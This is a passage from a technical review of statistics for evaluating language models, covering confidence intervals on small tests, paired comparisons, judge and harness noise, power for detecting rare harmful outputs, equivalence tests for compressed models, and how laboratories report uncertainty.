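| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The textbook rule was inaccurate because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template tests used 40 of the 85 available at one difficulty level and 30 of 40 at another, so different draws shared many templates and their scores varied less. Once Qiu's prediction accounted for this overlap, it was nearly exact at the median, though the errors from single pilots ranged from −13% to +16%.

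The larger ratio is the wrong correction for an ordinary confidence interval, which also assumes an unlimited supply. Qiu widened those intervals by the textbook factor, 2.77 for ten templates, and coverage on the concentrated designs returned to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, because ten are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

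Qiu's other main dataset was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The public results of earlier AI systems can serve as a free pilot study. When the tasks came from at least two repositories, results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted how much the scores of the other 119 would vary, to within 3% at the median. Scores varied 1.25 times as much with 40 tasks from two repositories as with 40 tasks chosen at random (the prediction was 1.27), or about as much as with 26 random tasks. With a single repository, the measured ratio was 1.16 and the prediction was 1.24. These figures are for a typical system, and individual systems varied considerably.

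The method failed for pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Even after widening, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. The pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61, so a pilot of this size was probably too small for pass@16.

Qiu studied the scores of single systems, but power usually concerns a difference between two. Qiu warns that on ten templates, gaps of ten points or more between candidate models can be noise. The warning applies if the candidates receive different problems. If they all answer the same ones, some of the variation between templates cancels out, and Qiu did not measure how much remains.

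### Tests with fewer than a few hundred questions

All of Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages over many independent observations follow the normal curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised tests have too few questions for the theorem to be reliable. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests.

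The most obvious failure occurs at a perfect score. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy θ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), calculated from θ instead of the observed score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the probability distribution obtained by treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updating on the results. Its lower end is also 84% in this example. Both intervals had close to the intended coverage at every test size.

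For clustered questions, Miller's corrected standard errors were also too small on small tests, and only a Bayesian model with clusters built in had the right coverage. That comparison favoured the Bayesian model because its structure matched the process that generated the data. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that non-Bayesian intervals can also be accurate when one person writes several of the texts in a test. To be accurate, the intervals must use a reduced effective number of texts and allow for how few people there are.

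For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues again found that the normal intervals had too little coverage on small tests. But when they set the two models' true accuracies equal, the normal and Bayesian intervals performed about equally well, and the Bayesian ones did better only as the accuracies diverged. The low coverage is therefore less of a problem for significance testing, because a false positive can only happen when the true accuracies are equal.

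Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are usually adequate when their assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests. They respond to the objection that Bayesian results depend on the starting assumptions by simulating cases where those assumptions were wrong. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. The slowest method took 200 milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

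Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods on small samples while building evalstats, a free software package that chooses a suitable method. For a single model's accuracy, normal intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 questions and 91% with 100, while Wilson intervals stayed around 95%. Those simulations included many accuracies close to 0 or 100%, where normal intervals do worst. On samples of the same sizes from real benchmark results, normal intervals contained the true value 85% and 95% of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals, for the success rates of AI agents that operate computers.

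For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary question to each of the two kinds of disagreement before applying a formula based on the normal distribution. In the simulations, the Bonett–Price interval's worst coverage was 92%, against 89% for Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, though it detected slightly fewer real differences. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Bootstrap intervals did badly, and the standard version had only 89% coverage even at 100 questions.

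Miller's paired significance test holds up better than his confidence intervals do. In Arawjo's simulations, the paired t-test, which is nearly identical to Miller's test, gave false positives 2.8% of the time on right-or-wrong scores, below the permitted 5%, although the rate reached 8.3% in the worst setting. Miller's advice to compare models question by question, allow for clusters and leave the temperature unchanged also holds up. An evaluator with a few hundred questions or fewer should replace the normal-approximation intervals, and one with only a few clusters should not rely on the clustered standard errors without a further correction.

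The sample-size formula is still a useful rough guide for small tests, because its inputs are usually less certain than the normal approximation it relies on. With 100 questions, one answer per question and the noise levels from Miller's 198-question example, the minimum detectable effect is about 19 points. A better interval would describe the uncertainty in the results more accurately, but detecting a much smaller difference would still take more questions or less noisy answers.

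## What current evaluations can detect: measurements from 2025 and 2026

Miller's sample-size formula requires values for question noise and answer noise, and he assumed both in his worked examples. Wang (2025) measured them in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. He gathered question-by-question results for many models on many tests and compared the models in more than 100,000 pairs.

### A rule of thumb for the error in a difference

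On most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error would be √2 times as large, so pairing reduces it about as much as doubling the number of questions would.

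On 500 tasks at 80% accuracy, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points. With one answer per task, a lead must reach 3.5 points to be significant, and the minimum detectable effect is 5.0 points. For Miller's example of 198 questions, at 50% accuracy, the rule gives a minimum detectable effect of about 10 points. Miller got 13 points by assuming noisier answers and less similar models than Wang found.

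Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty. Suppose two models have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, and this chance varies across questions along a U-shaped curve (a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p), so that most questions are either easy or nearly impossible for both models. The variance of one model's scores is p(1 − p), half of it question noise and half answer noise. The question noise cancels when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's, but the answer noise of the two models adds, so the variance of the difference is also p(1 − p).

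The rule doesn't hold when models score near chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, because many of their correct answers are guesses and the noise is closer to that of two unrelated models. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers and did not correct for clustered questions. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are clustered by code repository, so the five-point figure may be too low for it.

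### What repeated answers add

Which questions are hard differs somewhat between models, so pairing does not remove all the question noise. Wang found that the remaining question noise is usually smaller than the answer noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half of that due to answers. If the ratio is one half and accuracy is 80%, the minimum detectable effect falls from 5.0 points with one answer per problem to 3.0 with five and 2.2 with an unlimited number.

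Averaging helps even more when the models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). The standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the answers. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

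The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures. That fits Miller's argument that a lower temperature mostly turns answer noise into question noise.

Wang illustrates the combined benefit on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, for models with about 50% accuracy. The middle column gives Wang's figures in percentage points. These are thresholds for significance, although Wang calls them minimum detectable differences, so the last column adds the minimum detectable effects at 80% power.

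| Comparison | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 | 15 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 | 3–6 |

However, the average over many answers is not always what matters. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly is far better on average than one with a 60% chance, but both will score 100% if each answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

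Some developers of tests for AI agents accept fewer than 100 tasks, arguing that nobody can solve such hard tasks by guessing. Wang agrees that one solution to an important open problem would be convincing by itself. But if models almost never solve the tasks, most evaluations provide no information, and once models solve some of them, the scores are as noisy as usual.

### Error from judges, prompts and harnesses

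All these calculations treat the grading and the wording of the prompt as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much scores change when these vary. This matters most when another language model grades the answers. If that model is a lenient grader, adding questions gives a more precise estimate of the average score it assigns but does not correct for its leniency.

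Messing's safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three AI judges rated 141 responses from four models, using five versions of the judging prompt and eight repetitions. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the prompt's wording added 12.4%. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few to show how much judges vary in general, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one of them.

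The usual standard error, calculated from one judge and one prompt, omits all of this. In Messing's safety example and another on political ideology, it was 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected error was roughly two to three times as large. Using three judges and three prompts on the safety test would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

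More data can make a confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing had AI judges rate pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but only 78% with 2,000. Messing used the average verdict of all three judges and five prompts as the "true" value, so the result concerns consistency between judges, not agreement with people.

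On MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, Messing found that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on more questions and then on more prompts. The figure for prompt wording excludes a faulty fifth prompt, which did not tell models to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share to 70%.

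The MMLU result differs from Wang's finding that answer noise is usually the larger problem, partly because the two studies estimated different quantities. Messing estimated an average score, which includes the full variation in difficulty between questions, whereas Wang estimated differences between models, where most of that variation cancels. The kind of test also matters, because a one-letter answer leaves less room for chance than a long solution. An evaluator who wants to know a model's accuracy on MMLU should therefore add questions first, while one comparing two similar models on a fixed set of mathematics problems should collect more answers to each problem.

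Pairing may also remove some of the error that judges introduce. If a judge is equally lenient towards two models, the leniency cancels when an evaluator subtracts their scores, but a preference for one model's style does not cancel. Messing's analysis does not separate such preferences from other judge error, so the safety percentages do not show how much judge error would remain in a comparison.

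Messing did measure an error of this kind for agents. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, and some models suit a particular harness better than others do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model. If a claim is about harnesses in general, the difference between two models tested on one harness therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, even with unlimited tasks. The leaderboard's own intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but once Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

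### Power for rare failures

Safety tests often measure rare outputs, which makes improvements hard to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a new model that lowers the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test, or 3,679 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement.

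None of eight widely used test suites is that large. Kaur estimates that their power ranges from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power. These figures correspond to a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, the largest suite would have only about 47% power. If the original harm rate were 8%, four of the eight suites would be large enough to detect a drop to 4%. Two of the eight do not measure harmful outputs, so the percentages describe what tests of these sizes could detect and do not rank the suites.

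The figure of 4,670 assumes two unrelated sets of prompts, so it leaves out any gain from pairing. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, a paired test would need about 1,560 prompts, three times the size of AdvBench. If the failures were unrelated, pairing would save nothing. Wang's rule gives roughly 2,300, although Wang did not test it on harmful outputs.

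Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of eliciting no harmful outputs. If the true rate is 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and a test the size of AdvBench (520 prompts) would elicit no harmful outputs 59% of the time.

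These calculations require independent trials, and Kaur warns against overcounting them. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the model's last reply, has carried out one trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 leaves a related ambiguity about whether to count prompts or responses. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts for a harmful response. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The report doesn't include enough information to calculate the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

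### Showing that two models are equivalent

Developers sometimes hope to find no difference, as when they compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. They often describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. That claim needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within a margin chosen in advance.

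Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Only one version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the other was right on 8.54%. Their scores therefore differed by just 0.58 points, even though one was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the problems.

If the true difference is zero, showing equivalence within two points with 80% power takes about 3,780 problems. Singh calculates 2,730, which gives only about 60% power, because the formula allows for error in the estimate in only one direction, while an equivalence test can fail if the estimate is either too high or too low. Detecting a true two-point difference takes slightly fewer problems than showing equivalence, about 3,460, although Singh states that it takes more. If the true difference were one point, showing equivalence within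 two points would take about 10,900 problems.

Singh used public evaluation records to examine 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one task. Many of the tests were too small to show either a difference or equivalence. Among community-made versions of 2023-era models, 26.5% of comparisons showed a significant difference and 4.9% showed equivalence within two points, leaving about 69% inconclusive. For newer versions from one company, 78% were inconclusive. Even among 145 compressed models that exactly matched the original's score, 128 got a different set of questions right.

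Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence. None stated a margin in advance or came with question-level results for the tasks it relied on. However, of the 11 claims that reported enough to check test size, 10 used enough questions for a two-point margin, assuming the models disagreed about as often as similar models did in the public records. This remains true with the corrected formula.

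A comparison of compression methods, rather than of two finished models, must also account for variation in the compression process. Both methods in Singh's experiment use a sample of text to adjust the compressed model. Singh repeated the process with five different samples, and in five of eight combinations of model and test, which method did better depended on the sample.

### How small a benchmark can be

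To save money, some developers test models on a small subset of a benchmark's questions. Specialised methods choose the questions that best predict how models rank on the full benchmark, and some researchers have recommended using as few as ten. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested these methods on four benchmarks, using existing results from 366 or 470 models.

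They used up to 300 of the models to select the questions, then checked how often the selected questions ranked pairs of the remaining models in the same order as the full benchmark. They repeated this 50 times with different divisions of the models and questions. They measured reliability as the smallest accuracy gap at which the selection matches the full benchmark's order at least 80% of the time.

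With ten questions, the best method, Anchor Points, could reliably order models only if they were at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points groups questions that models tend to get right or wrong together and picks one from each group. With ten random MMLU questions, the gap had to be at least 20 points. With about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the specialised methods, and all of them could order models two points apart.

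Ordering two models correctly 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors between them, compared with 2.80 for a significance test with 80% power. A random selection of questions that correctly orders models two points apart 80% of the time therefore has a minimum detectable effect of about 6.7 points. The lower standard may be enough for a rough ranking, but not for choosing between similar models. Among 32 models with eight billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any selection of 25 questions to order reliably.

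### What researchers and laboratories report

Most papers that introduce a benchmark report no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% chose any of their questions by random sampling, which the usual formulas for uncertainty assume. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies published only on their own websites.

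When evaluations report error bars, these often include only part of the error. Messing lists several agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. These intervals leave out question noise, and the omission matters more as the number of runs increases. Under Wang's model of difficulty, the standard error of a five-run average would be about 60% too small. OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-5 in 2025 and acknowledged that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

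Reports from 2026 are uneven in how they treat statistical uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the model's resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). It also calls a decline on one image test "not statistically significant". According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the launch announcement said its scores "are the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons.

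Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate accuracy, because the highest score is often from a lucky run. Suppose a model's true accuracy on 500 tasks were 80% at each of five effort settings, and OpenAI ran each setting once. Under Wang's statistical model, the best of the five scores would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if one setting is clearly better than the rest or if each score averages several runs.

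Anthropic has published standard errors for at least some results. Vellum, an AI software company, reports that they were 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Opus 5 29.0% and Fable 5 24.7%. Fable 5.1's lead is far too large to be chance, but the 4.3-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is only about one standard error by Wang's rule.

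Readers cannot make a paired comparison between models from different companies if they have only the average scores. Digital Applied (2026), reviewing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, notes that Anthropic averaged its own scores over five trials but took competitors' scores from their published reports. For two models at 80% accuracy on 500 questions, with five answers to each question and the MATH500 ratio of question noise to answer noise, the minimum detectable effect is about 5.8 points with only the averages. It would be 3.0 points with question-level results, which Wang urges benchmark organisers to release.
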